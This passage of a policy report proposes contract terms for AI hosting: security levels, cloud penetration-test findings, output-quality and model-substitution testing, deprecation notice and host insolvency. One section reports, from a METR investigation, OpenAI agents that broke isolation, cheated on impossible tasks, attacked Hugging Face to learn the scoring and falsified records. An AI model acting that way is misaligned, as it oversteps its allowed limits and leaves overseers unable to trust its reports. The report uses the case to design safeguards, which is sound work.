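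Customers of such a data centre would have to accept limited connections to the outside, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends this kind of data centre for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a poor fit for an airline's chatbot, which needs a connection to the booking system and whose developer will want to update the model. A coordinator that required SL5 everywhere would shut down many of the services it was trying to protect.

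The original five levels cover only the theft of weights. In August 2025, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, extended SL5 to tampering and sabotage in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A hosting contract needs this extension because an intruder who alters a model can harm its users without taking anything. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five similar levels for the research ideas behind a model, which an employee can give away in a brief conversation. A host can do less to protect these ideas, since most of the people who know them work for the developer.

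Standards bodies are now writing documents that a contract could cite. In July, NIST (2026) published a workshop agenda with talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard", an SL5 "overlay" and a security framework for AI data centres. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of controls, such as NIST's, to a particular use by selecting controls, changing them and filling in values such as time limits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also favours adding AI-specific controls to a proven baseline. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published requirements for platforms that host AI, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

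The contract could cite a dated version of one of these documents, which would settle most arguments about what a level requires. It would also need a way to adopt later versions. ICANN's registries, for example, agree in advance to follow future policies.

### What happened when someone tested 25 AI clouds

Many hosts seem to struggle with much more basic precautions. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested 25 providers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reported the results in August. "Neocloud" is the industry's name for a specialist GPU cloud.

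The providers gave SemiAnalysis 32 clusters, which the researchers examined with an ordinary customer's access. They started by checking for outdated software and moved on to full security audits. They looked only for known types of flaw, using public descriptions, their own experience and AI models with the usual safety restrictions.

On one cluster, the researchers could list 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. At another provider, a monitoring system let them read records from every customer, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.

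In the worst case, several faults together let one customer run programs on another's machines. The researchers demonstrated this between two accounts they controlled. The cluster's software was at least two years out of date. A company selling access to open-weight models used the same infrastructure, so an intruder could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the replies. The researchers had to follow up for months before the provider fixed the problem.

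Another result shows why RAND asks for independent layers. At several providers, the researchers escaped from a container through a flaw that Nvidia had already fixed. The container ran inside a virtual machine, which still separated them from other customers. They didn't try to escape from the virtual machine, so the test doesn't show how strong that second layer was.

It's hard to derive a failure rate from these tests, because the article mostly describes individual cases. Providers also knew who was testing them, so some may have prepared, though one blamed a fault on its rush to supply the machines. SemiAnalysis sells research on this market and benefits from attention. Still, the faults were specific, and providers later fixed them.

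SemiAnalysis didn't name the providers with the serious faults. It followed responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw to a company privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. SemiAnalysis gave providers 90 days, and none missed the deadline. When a provider was slow or hostile, the researchers told its customers, potential customers and investors. They did name Microsoft's Azure for running an outdated Nvidia driver, a much less serious fault.

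Withholding a provider's name protects its customers until a security flaw is repaired, but afterward it mostly protects the provider, because companies choosing a cloud can't tell which providers were careless. SemiAnalysis relies on providers to lend it machines, so it may find it hard to embarrass them. A coordinator with a contractual right to test could name the providers that had flaws once it had confirmed the repairs.

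### Six clauses

A contract could start by requiring a security level for each model. RAND doesn't specify which models need which level, and a host can't easily judge how dangerous a customer's model would be in the wrong hands. So the developer or a coordinator would have to classify the model and tell the host.

SL3 is a sensible minimum for a closed frontier model because it is the lowest level designed to stop insiders, and the experts disagreed only about its details. But it isn't designed to stop a capable state. A 2025 report, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that neither existing data centres nor AI labs could prevent state hackers from stealing weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that data centres are not on track to meet this threat. For a model that states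 would badly want, the contract could add SL4 precautions one at a time as they become practical.

A second clause would require specific controls against faults that are easy to define. The host might have to give each customer separate management software, keep customers off the management network and clean every machine before renting it to someone else. The cleaning duty needs careful wording because some network cards contain a small computer with its own software, which Nanos and colleagues note is unaffected by reinstalling the server. A host that had agreed only to wipe the disks could give the next customer a compromised machine without breaching the contract.

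The contract should also restrict the host's own staff, who should normally have no access to the weights. One provider in the tests had a single key that opened every machine in the cluster. It would be safer to ban permanent access, require the customer's approval for each session and make the host send the customer a log of what the technician did. Frontier developers already tend to rent bare metal and give the host only read access to their systems, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some of the experts in the 2024 study wanted developers to limit their own access to weights to the low tens of people, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

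A flow-down clause would extend these duties to a host's landlords, its repair firms and the companies whose machines it resells. SemiAnalysis put some hosts in the lowest group of its 2025 ratings partly because their GPU suppliers lacked a basic security audit, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers to be as secure as the organisation they supply.

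Incident notices should cover serious attempts and newly discovered flaws as well as successful break-ins. The visible text of OpenAI's contract doesn't clearly require this. The host could warn affected customers within hours and send the coordinator a technical account a few days later. The early warnings should be private, because a public description of an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers. Nvidia has a programme through which it tells members about flaws before the public announcement, so that they can prepare repairs. A contract could require hosts to join it.

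Finally, the contract should give independent testers the right to enter the system, return after a repair and publish their findings after a fixed period. The right to publish matters because hosts have a reason to resist it. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften an earlier finding, saying it could damage the brand.

### Should a clause name controls or results?

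*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It distinguishes between requirements that prescribe controls, requirements that set an outcome, and requirements that depend on a risk assessment. Its strictest proposal for AI combines all three.

Named controls are easy to check, and the host knows roughly what they will cost before it signs. But they go out of date. A clause written in January that requires version 5 of a program would still allow version 5 in June, even if someone had found a security flaw in it by then. A better clause would require the host to install each important fix within, say, seven days of its release, or switch off the affected feature. Many hosts would have to change their practices to comply. Nanos and colleagues found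 that only a handful had automated systems for tracking security notices, and that most of the others updated their software monthly or less often.

At the other extreme, a contract could require only that nobody steals the weights. The host could choose the cheapest effective precautions, and would pay if they failed. But both sides may fail to notice a theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. The loss could also exceed the host's liability cap or its entire wealth. A host has too little reason to spend money on security if a theft probably won't be discovered and the host wouldn't pay the full loss if it were.

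The best result for a contract to require is one that a tester can try to disprove. For instance, the contract might require that a skilled team with an ordinary customer's account and two weeks can't reach another customer's data. The host could choose its own design, and the customer could find out that the design was bad without waiting for a real theft. SemiAnalysis's tests were fairly close to this.

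Some duties are hard to check with such a test. A tester can't easily try to bribe a technician or place a spy at a supplier, so the contract should name the controls for vetting staff and choosing suppliers. It should also name controls where one mistake would expose everyone, because two weeks of testing might miss that mistake.

### What each check can prove

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
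|---|---|---|
| Certificate, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | An auditor examined the host's security processes | Faults outside the audit's scope or introduced after it |
| Site audit | Guards, locks, visitor records and the handling of old disks | Software flaws, and habits that change when the auditor leaves |
| Penetration test | A particular attack works | Holes that the testers had no time, skill or permission to find |
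| Hardware attestation | A particular chip started with approved software | Flaws in that software, and most problems outside the chip |

A certificate is useful mainly for ruling out hosts that have never organised their security. It may cover only part of a company, so customers should check that it includes the data centre they will use. Guo and Tomlinson argue that traditional audits depend on snapshots, whereas AI data centres change constantly and need automatic records of who used which data.

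ICANN gives ten days' notice before a visit, which would give a careless host time to find its missing visitor logs and remove unknown devices. A security contract should therefore allow some unannounced visits, with the host's staff escorting the auditor so that the visit doesn't itself create a security risk.

Penetration tests provide the most convincing evidence of security flaws, but a clean result applies only to what the team tested. Azure passed some of SemiAnalysis's checks on one cluster and failed the driver check on two, so a test of one cluster is weak evidence about another, even at the same company.

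Hardware attestation can check every suitable machine each time it starts. It forms part of confidential computing, in which a chip protects data from the people who operate it. In a typical system, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the host and keeps the key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The developer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built in.
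4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.
5. If both are right, the developer sends the key in a form that only this chip can use, and the chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The random number prevents the host from reusing an old answer. If a technician changes the software, the fingerprint changes and the developer withholds the key. Anthropic describes the goal as letting the model's owner, the data's owner and the host keep their secrets without trusting each other.

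They would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The approved software could also contain a flaw that lets an attacker copy the weights after the chip has decrypted them. The experts in the 2024 study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although RAND judged at the time that it wasn't ready for production. A contract could require attestation wherever the host's chips support it and keep the other checks for whatever happens outside the chip.

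### When the customer's software attacks

The duties described so far all protect a customer from its host and from outside attackers. But in July 2026, a developer's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes hacking exercises that OpenAI gave its agents, intending to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received exercises that were accidentally impossible, and looked for ways to cheat instead. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

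Three investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand long records, so the exact numbers could be somewhat wrong. OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, but METR states that it disclosed any important removals.

Hugging Face was not OpenAI's host in this incident, but agents that can break into an outside company might also attack their own host's management systems or the host's other customers. The host can't prevent this alone if the contract bars it from inspecting what the customer is running.

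The customer should therefore owe some security duties too. The contract could require it to warn the host before running agents on hacking exercises, and to keep them on machines that the host can disconnect without interrupting a public service. A narrow right to block outgoing traffic from the test machines would let the host stop an attack while ChatGPT kept running. To discourage abuse of this right, the contract could require the host to show its evidence for the block to the customer immediately and to the coordinator afterwards.

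Someone also needs to keep records that the agents can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated. If the host logs which outside addresses the machines contact and how much data they send, investigators can compare that log with the customer's account. The host can keep this log without reading any prompts or weights.

A customer should have to report an incident, and warn the victim, as soon as it has good reason to suspect its own software. According to the timeline in Nanos and colleagues, Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice its side of the incident until 19 July and publicly took responsibility two days later. Faster reporting would have required faster detection, so the customer should also have to monitor its riskiest experiments while they run. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent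 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had developed a general method of cheating within four hours. The 72-hour deadline in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is far too long for an attack that is still spreading.

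## What would a promise of stable service cover?

A host can keep out every intruder and still give an airline bad service. Suppose a traveller asks the airline's chatbot for a later flight, and it wrongly replies within a second that there are none. An ordinary availability monitor would count this as a success because the server answered.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a host can nominally support a standard interface and still return wrong status codes or empty error messages. An overloaded host can also reply instantly that it has too many requests, in which case the server is working but the customer gets no output.

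A stability duty should therefore contain at least four promises that a tester can measure. The terms in the last column are only illustrations:

| Promise | What a tester measures | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of valid requests that get a complete answer | 99.9 percent each month |
| Speed and capacity | Waiting time and output speed at an agreed load | 95 percent of answers start within two seconds, with up to 500 requests at once |
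| Unchanged behaviour | Accuracy on a private set of tasks | No fall of three points or more from the agreed baseline |
| Notice | Days between the warning and the change | 180 days before retirement, 30 before smaller changes |

On bare metal, the host and the developer would have to divide these promises between them. A model-serving platform can reasonably owe all four.

### Availability and speed

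The contract should measure availability in requests as well as minutes, because a host might refuse one request in 20 during a busy hour without ever being completely down. A refusal should count as a failure if the customer was within its agreed limit.

Li and colleagues measure the two main parts of speed, which are the time to first token (the wait before the answer starts to arrive) and the tokens per second after that. A token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word. Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply, so for them a contract should also limit the wait for the first visible text. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports that this wait can be tens of seconds longer.

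A contract should set a time limit for the slowest 1 or 5 percent of requests, because an average doesn't show how slow those are. Gao and colleagues tested 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The median wait for the first token was between 0.18 and 0.36 seconds, but on the worst service one request in 100 took 1.2 seconds or more. Output speed ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second. The contract should also require testing at the promised load, because a host that answers a single request quickly may be slow when it handles 100 at once.

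### Same model, different answers

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 hosts of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same questions. Accuracy on school maths problems ranged from 56 to 96 percent. Scores on a general-knowledge test ranged only from 78 to 84 percent, so a contract that tested only knowledge would have missed the much larger gap in maths.

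Across the models in the study, higher prices went with faster answers but not with more accurate ones. Cloudflare, the host with the lowest maths score, charged about six times as much as the cheapest host, which scored 96 percent.

He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest acceptable host changed in 4 of 17 comparisons in the first repeat and 2 of 18 in the second. Most of these changes happened because a host had availability problems or left the market, but in one case a host's accuracy had fallen. A host that passes a test when it signs the contract may therefore fail it a month later.

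The study used at most 150 questions per test and sent all of them through one intermediary, so small differences between hosts mean little. Its results also don't show why the weak host failed. In an early run, the researchers' own settings cut answers short and made a strong model look weak. A host that fails a contractual test should therefore be able to see the evidence and ask for a retest.

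Serving software, the program that runs a model and handles requests, can cause large differences in the model's answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) found that changing only this software often moved accuracy by several percentage points. In the most striking case, cited in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one model's maths score varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also found that changing one component of one program altered the text of 39 to 55 percent of answers.

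The promise should therefore be about how well the model does its tasks, because a contract can't sensibly promise identical wording. Testers also have less control than they used to, because the October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface no longer accepts the settings that control how random Claude's answers are, according to the company's *Model deprecations*.

### Moonshot's test for its hosts

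Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, built a public test because hosts were serving Kimi K2 inconsistently and customers could not easily check, according to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test focuses on tool calls, which are structured commands from a model to other software. The airline's chatbot would need one tool call to search for flights and another to change a booking. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

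vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran the test's 4,000 requests on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no badly formed ones. Kimi K2 on vLLM produced 218. The main cause was that vLLM dropped a setting that tells the model to start its reply, so the model often just continued the conversation in plain text.

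After Moonshot and the engineer fixed this and another formatting fault, the number rose to about 1,000. But having the right weights wasn't enough to reproduce Moonshot's service. Roughly 300 more calls still had errors, partly because that service includes an extra program that stops the model from calling tools the customer hasn't offered.

Nobody had cheated, and an availability monitor would not have detected a problem. Even in the first run, vLLM returned 3,997 responses to 4,000 requests, or 99.9 percent. But an airline chatbot running on it would have discussed flight changes fluently and usually failed to make them.

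Moonshot AI released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists the test's six parts: a check of the host's settings, and tests of reading text in images, visual reasoning, long maths problems, tool calls and programming. The long problems can reveal memory faults and damage from compression that short ones miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

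Moonshot also lets hosts test new models before release and plans to publish a ranking. A coordinator could do both. Early access helps honest hosts find faults before customers do and gives them a reason to cooperate. But an independent tester would be more credible than Moonshot, which itself sells access to Kimi and so benefits when other hosts look bad.

### Catching a cheaper model

A dishonest host could secretly use a cheaper model for one request in ten and charge for the advertised one. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this that needs only the text of the answers:

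1. The tester sends the host 200 ordinary prompts.
2. The tester uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
3. It adjusts for honest differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
4. It counts the answers that still look very unlikely. Too many suggest that another model wrote some of them.

The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. When the researchers simulated a host that swapped 10 percent of its answers, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

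It did badly when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and in one set-up it almost never detected the substitution. Services that used heavily compressed weights also passed when the answers were short. *Token Arena* found that a milder form of compression lowered scores by 4 to 7 points on maths and programming but showed no difference on a simple knowledge test, so tests of hard tasks are a useful addition. Its exact figures should be treated with some caution because it gives two different sizes for its largest accuracy gap.

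The second step requires the model's weights. Anyone can test a host of an open-weight model this way, but only Anthropic or someone it trusts could test a host of Claude.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many requests a tester needs. If a host swaps a share *s* of its answers, and a tester can recognise a swapped answer with probability *q*, the number of requests needed for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one is about:

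ln(20) ÷ (*s* × *q*)

If a provider swaps 10 percent of answers and the tester has a 30 percent chance of recognising each swapped answer, the tester needs about 100 requests to detect the swapping. If the chance is only 3 percent, the tester needs about 1,000. For compressed models, the paper found that this chance depends heavily on the question and the model.

The strongest evidence of real substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 reseller services with a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from its answers, and 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Fingerprint tests can be wrong, and the study doesn't claim to prove any seller's intent. Most of these resellers also hide who they are, so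 they are unlikely to sign a coordinator's contract. Among established hosts, honest mistakes are probably more common than deliberate substitution.

### How many questions show a decline?

Suppose the airline's model answers 90 percent of test questions correctly, and the contract treats a fall to 87 percent as a breach. A small test can't reliably distinguish a real decline of that size from random variation.

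Statisticians commonly allow a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when there is none, and ask for an 80 percent chance (the test's "power") of noticing a real one. The number of independent questions for each version is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and 0.03 is the fall in accuracy. Because the last term is squared, small declines are much harder to detect:

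| Accuracy falls from 90 percent to | Questions needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 200 |
| 85 percent | 680 |
| 87 percent | 1,770 |
| 89 percent | 14,750 |

With 150 questions, a tester could reliably detect a fall only if it was about 12 points or more. Asking the same question ten times is not equivalent to asking ten independent questions.

Giving both versions the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose the new version gets 5 percent of all the questions wrong that the old one got right, and 2 percent right that the old one got wrong. The overall fall is still three points, but a test that uses only the changed answers needs about 600 questions to detect it.

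Running the test is usually cheap. At 5 cents an answer, testing two versions on 1,770 questions each would cost $177. If each question were instead a long programming job costing $2, the test would cost about $7,100. Writing the questions may cost far more. At $20 of an expert's time per question, 1,770 questions would cost $35,400. Rather than have every customer pay for this separately, a coordinator could write one set and use it to test every host of the same model.

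Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A host tested every month at the 5 percent significance level would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least one test a year even if it had changed nothing. The contract should therefore require a second failure, on new questions, before any penalty. This cuts the yearly chance of a false penalty to about 3 percent, but also lowers the chance of catching a real three-point fall in a given month from 80 to 64 percent.

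The calculation assumes that the host treats test questions like any others. A host that recognises them can send them to the full model and give everyone else a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that hosts can evade audits this way, by compressing the model, or by swapping it at random. Moonshot's fixed, public prompts are good for finding honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could easily recognise them.

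A coordinator should keep its questions private, replace them regularly and send them from ordinary customer accounts at ordinary times. The contract should also ban special treatment for tests, as ICANN's contract with Verisign does. Each question loses some value after its first use because the host may have a copy in its records, so the cost of writing questions would recur.

### How much warning do customers get?

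Developers retire old models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The minimum notice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promise differs widely:

| Company | Stated minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, and possibly two weeks for previews |
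| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Microsoft (July 2025 policy) | 60 days for generally available models, and 30 days before it upgrades a preview |

Anthropic now gives little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, 60 days later. In 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months' notice. But it also publishes an earliest likely retirement date for each current model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 should remain available until at least 9 November 2027.

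OpenAI promises more but doesn't always seem to deliver it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, three months later. Both appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice. A customer on OpenAI's community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI's policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI didn't state in its list of retirements whether it relied on that exception.

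The policy can also change. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* didn't include image models in the three-month category. By November it did, and OpenAI gave users of one image model exactly three months' notice. A contract would prevent a company from shortening the notice period for existing customers by editing a web page.

Retirement dates also depend on who sells the model. In mid-2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 on its commercial cloud in October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. It planned to keep the same version for government customers until October 2027. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's platform also had their own retirement dates for Claude. An airline that keeps a second host as a backup should check that the second host won't retire the model first.

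The government schedule suggests that keeping an old model running for an extra year is mainly a question of cost. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A contract could fix the price of such an extension in advance.

Sixty days seems short for the airline, which has to choose a replacement, test it, rewrite its instructions and check that bookings still work. Six months would be a better default, with both versions available for most of that time. *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* (Walter, 2026) suggests that customers also ask for a right to leave if a change seriously affects their business.

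Smaller changes need notice too. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) advises customers to define the model in the contract, including its version and how the provider updates it. The definition should also cover compression, serving software and default settings, since a host can change any of these without changing the model's name.

### What if a model needs an urgent safety fix?

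A promise of unchanged behaviour could force a provider to keep a dangerous model running. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reports that some users protested because they felt the model understood them. Critics had called one version of GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI had given its successor more safeguards to detect health concerns and discourage users from becoming attached to it. A strict promise would have entitled the protesting users to the behaviour that OpenAI was trying to change.

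This is a good objection to an absolute promise, but a contract can include an exception for safety fixes. The exception needs limits, because a hurried fix can also do harm. For example, a new filter against questions about weapons might stop the airline's chatbot from telling a hunter how to pack a knife.

Existing exceptions are too loose. OpenAI may shorten its notice for "safety or compliance concerns", and Microsoft reserves a right to emergency retirement if a model has compliance or security problems. Neither policy sets a clear test for what counts as an emergency. A better exception might read:

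1. The provider may change, restrict or withdraw a model without the usual notice if it has evidence that waiting would create a serious risk of injury, crime, loss of data or a breach of the law.
2. It must choose the least disruptive measure that deals with the risk in time.
3. It must warn customers beforehand if it safely can, and otherwise within 24 hours. The warning must explain what has changed and which uses it may affect.
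4. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but must give them to the coordinator.
5. Within 14 days, it must run the agreed tests on the old and new versions and give customers the results.
6. After 30 days, it must restore the old behaviour, show the coordinator that the risk remains, or let customers leave without penalty.
7. It may not use this exception to save money or to move customers to a newer product.

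The provider can act to stop an immediate danger without the coordinator's approval, much as ICANN's board can impose a temporary policy in an emergency. The provider can justify its action later, and the coordinator can then review the evidence.

The tests in the fifth term would help expose abuse. For example, a host might move customers to a compressed model and call it a security update. If accuracy has fallen and the host can't show the coordinator that the change removed a danger, it has broken its promise of unchanged behaviour.

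## How could a service continue if its host failed or withdrew?

Notice periods and accuracy tests only help while the host is still operating. If the airline's host suddenly runs out of money, the right to six months' notice becomes a claim against a company that can't pay. A continuity duty therefore has to require that a replacement be in place while the host is still financially sound.

What the replacement needs depends on why the host stopped:

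| Cause | What usually still works | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | The machines, and the staff while someone pays them | Money that creditors can't take, keys held outside the host, and a second host for when the money runs out |
| Physical loss, such as a fire | The company and its bank account | Powered machines elsewhere, with a current copy of the weights, and staff and keys that weren't in the building |
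| Commercial withdrawal | Everything, until the notice period ends | Enough notice, new capacity, and licences that let another host run the software and the model |
| Government order | Everything except permission to run the model | A different model that the order doesn't cover |

In every case, someone must test the replacement in advance, because a copy that has never served a customer may not work. Insolvency is the best documented cause of a host's failure or withdrawal, because two hosting companies failed in 2022 and 2023.

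### UKCloud

UKCloud hosted systems for the British government, the health service and the police. In the year to March 2020, it made a net loss of £16.5 million on revenue of £38.2 million, according to Trendall (2022) in *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services*. More than a year before it collapsed, its accounts showed that it needed another £30 million to keep trading (Computer Weekly, 2022).

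On 25 October 2022 a court ordered UKCloud's liquidation and appointed the official receiver, a government official, to sell the company's assets and pay its creditors. Running servers at a loss would leave less for the creditors, so the Cabinet Office agreed to cover the receiver's costs and any claims against him. Hansard's *Written Statements* (2022) records the government's view that a normal liquidation couldn't have protected public services.

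The managers helping the receiver initially promised customers business as usual, but in November they raised prices about sevenfold, backdated to the start of the month, because the liquidator couldn't legally run the company at a loss. A customer that had paid £50,000 a month now owed more than £350,000, and the managers wouldn't guarantee service to anyone who didn't pay. One software supplier to the health service had worked out before the collapse that it needed three months to move.

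By 22 February 2023, all of UKCloud's cloud services had ended and its customers had moved to other suppliers, according to the Insolvency Service's *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*. In *Contingent Liabilities*, the responsible minister, Quin (2023), reported that the funding need peaked at £20 million and that public services had no unexpected disruption. The Cabinet Office had originally estimated a cost of up to £40 million, and by May 2024 it had recovered £2.5 million of the £20 million, according to *Cabinet Office counts cost of UKCloud collapse* (Trendall, 2024).

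An AI host would be harder to rescue than UKCloud. Most government departments had left UKCloud before it failed, according to the Cabinet Office, and the remaining customers could rent ordinary servers from several large cloud providers. A developer that suddenly needs thousands of GPUs during a shortage may not be able to get them at any price.

### Cyxtera

Cyxtera, an American company, rented out space, power and bare-metal machines in more than 60 data centres. It had over 2,300 customers and about $1 billion of debt. In April 2023 it missed an interest payment.

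Cyxtera (2023) disclosed the terms on which its lenders gave it more time and another $50 million. It had to appoint a chief restructuring officer acceptable to them, add independent directors, follow an approved budget and meet deadlines for finding a buyer. If it missed a deadline, it would normally have to give up the sale and reorganise its debts. Cyxtera's customers weren't parties to this agreement.

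In June 2023 Cyxtera filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which an American company usually keeps operating while it reorganises its debts under court supervision. Alvarez & Marsal's *Pre-Filing Report of the Proposed Information Officer* (2023), written for a Canadian court, describes the orders that kept the data centres running. Creditors couldn't seize equipment, and utilities couldn't cut off the power. Cyxtera could also pay its staff and its most important suppliers what it already owed them.

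The lenders provided a loan of about $200 million, of which only $150 million was new money and the rest replaced what they had lent in May. Alvarez & Marsal thought Cyxtera's Canadian operations might have stopped immediately without the loan. The lenders also got priority over other creditors (Koza, 2023, *Affidavit of Eric Koza*).

Cyxtera was a much better business than UKCloud. Its budget for the first 13 weeks forecast $154.9 million in receipts and $143.5 million in operating costs, so it could cover its operating costs before counting debt and bankruptcy costs. That gave lenders a business worth saving, whereas UKCloud was losing money on its ordinary business and needed a government to keep it going.

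Cyxtera reported that its platform ran without interruption, but some customers still had to move. DCD's *Cyxtera rejects lease at Stack-owned data center in the Elk Grove, Illinois* (2023) reports that the company gave up leases in Illinois, Washington state and Amsterdam, and hoped to move the Illinois customers to another of its sites. An affiliate of the investment company Brookfield bought most of the business for $775 million in a sale that closed in January 2024, according to Davis Polk's *Cyxtera Technologies emerges from chapter 11*.

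Landlords also helped decide which sites survived. Converge Digest's *Brookfield to acquire Cyxtera for $775 million* reports that Cyxtera agreed with one landlord, Digital Realty, to leave six sites, while Brookfield bought the property under seven others. Digital Realty planned to spend $55 million buying out Cyxtera's leases in Singapore and Frankfurt, according to Weil (2023). A customer in Frankfurt could therefore lose its host because of a deal between Cyxtera and Digital Realty.

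### The continuity-funding gap

In *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026), independent researcher Claudia Koon Ghee Wee named this problem the "continuity-funding gap". The gap is the money needed to keep a service running, move it or close it safely, minus the money that someone can lawfully use in time.

Suppose a host spends $20 million a month serving a developer. The developer needs three months to move to another host, and the move costs $5 million, so the total is $65 million. The host has $50 million in the bank, but $40 million of that is in a locked account for its lenders. An insurer will pay it another $30 million in six months. The host can therefore use only $10 million in time, which leaves a gap of $55 million even though its cash and insurance payment total $80 million.

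Lenders control much of this money without being parties to the service contract. Koon cites Builder.ai, a software company that became insolvent in 2025 after a lender took most of its money. The article also describes a company that borrowed $27.3 billion for a Louisiana data centre campus that Meta will lease. Subject to conditions, Meta must make a capped payment if the leases end and the property has lost too much value. The payment would help repay investors but wouldn't keep services running there.

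Lenders often want the service to continue, as Cyxtera's did, because customers' payments repay the loan. Their interests change if the machines would earn more from another customer or sell for a good price at auction.

A coordinator could therefore ask each host's main lenders for an agreement. The lenders might promise to give 30 days' warning before seizing cash or machines, and to leave enough in the accounts to pay for power and staff during that time. The developer could get the right to pay the host's electricity bill directly and deduct the amount from what it owes the host. Lenders would charge higher interest for these promises, but they would be much cheaper to arrange before a crisis than during one.

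### What bankruptcy law can block

OpenAI's and Meta's right to leave an insolvent CoreWeave may be unenforceable in an American bankruptcy. A clause that ends a contract merely because one side has become insolvent, called an *ipso facto* clause, is generally unenforceable there. If every customer could leave on the day a company filed for bankruptcy, few companies would recover. One of the first orders in Cyxtera's case restated this protection.

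A takeover clause faces a different obstacle, the automatic stay, which bars most actions against a bankrupt company or its property unless the court allows them. A coordinator would probably violate the stay if it sent engineers to take control of a bankrupt host's machines.

A bankrupt host can ask the court to let it reject unprofitable contracts. If it rejects a developer's contract, the developer gets a claim for damages, which usually ranks behind secured lenders' claims. OpenAI could end up with such a claim instead of the transition period it negotiated with CoreWeave, just when it needed that period.

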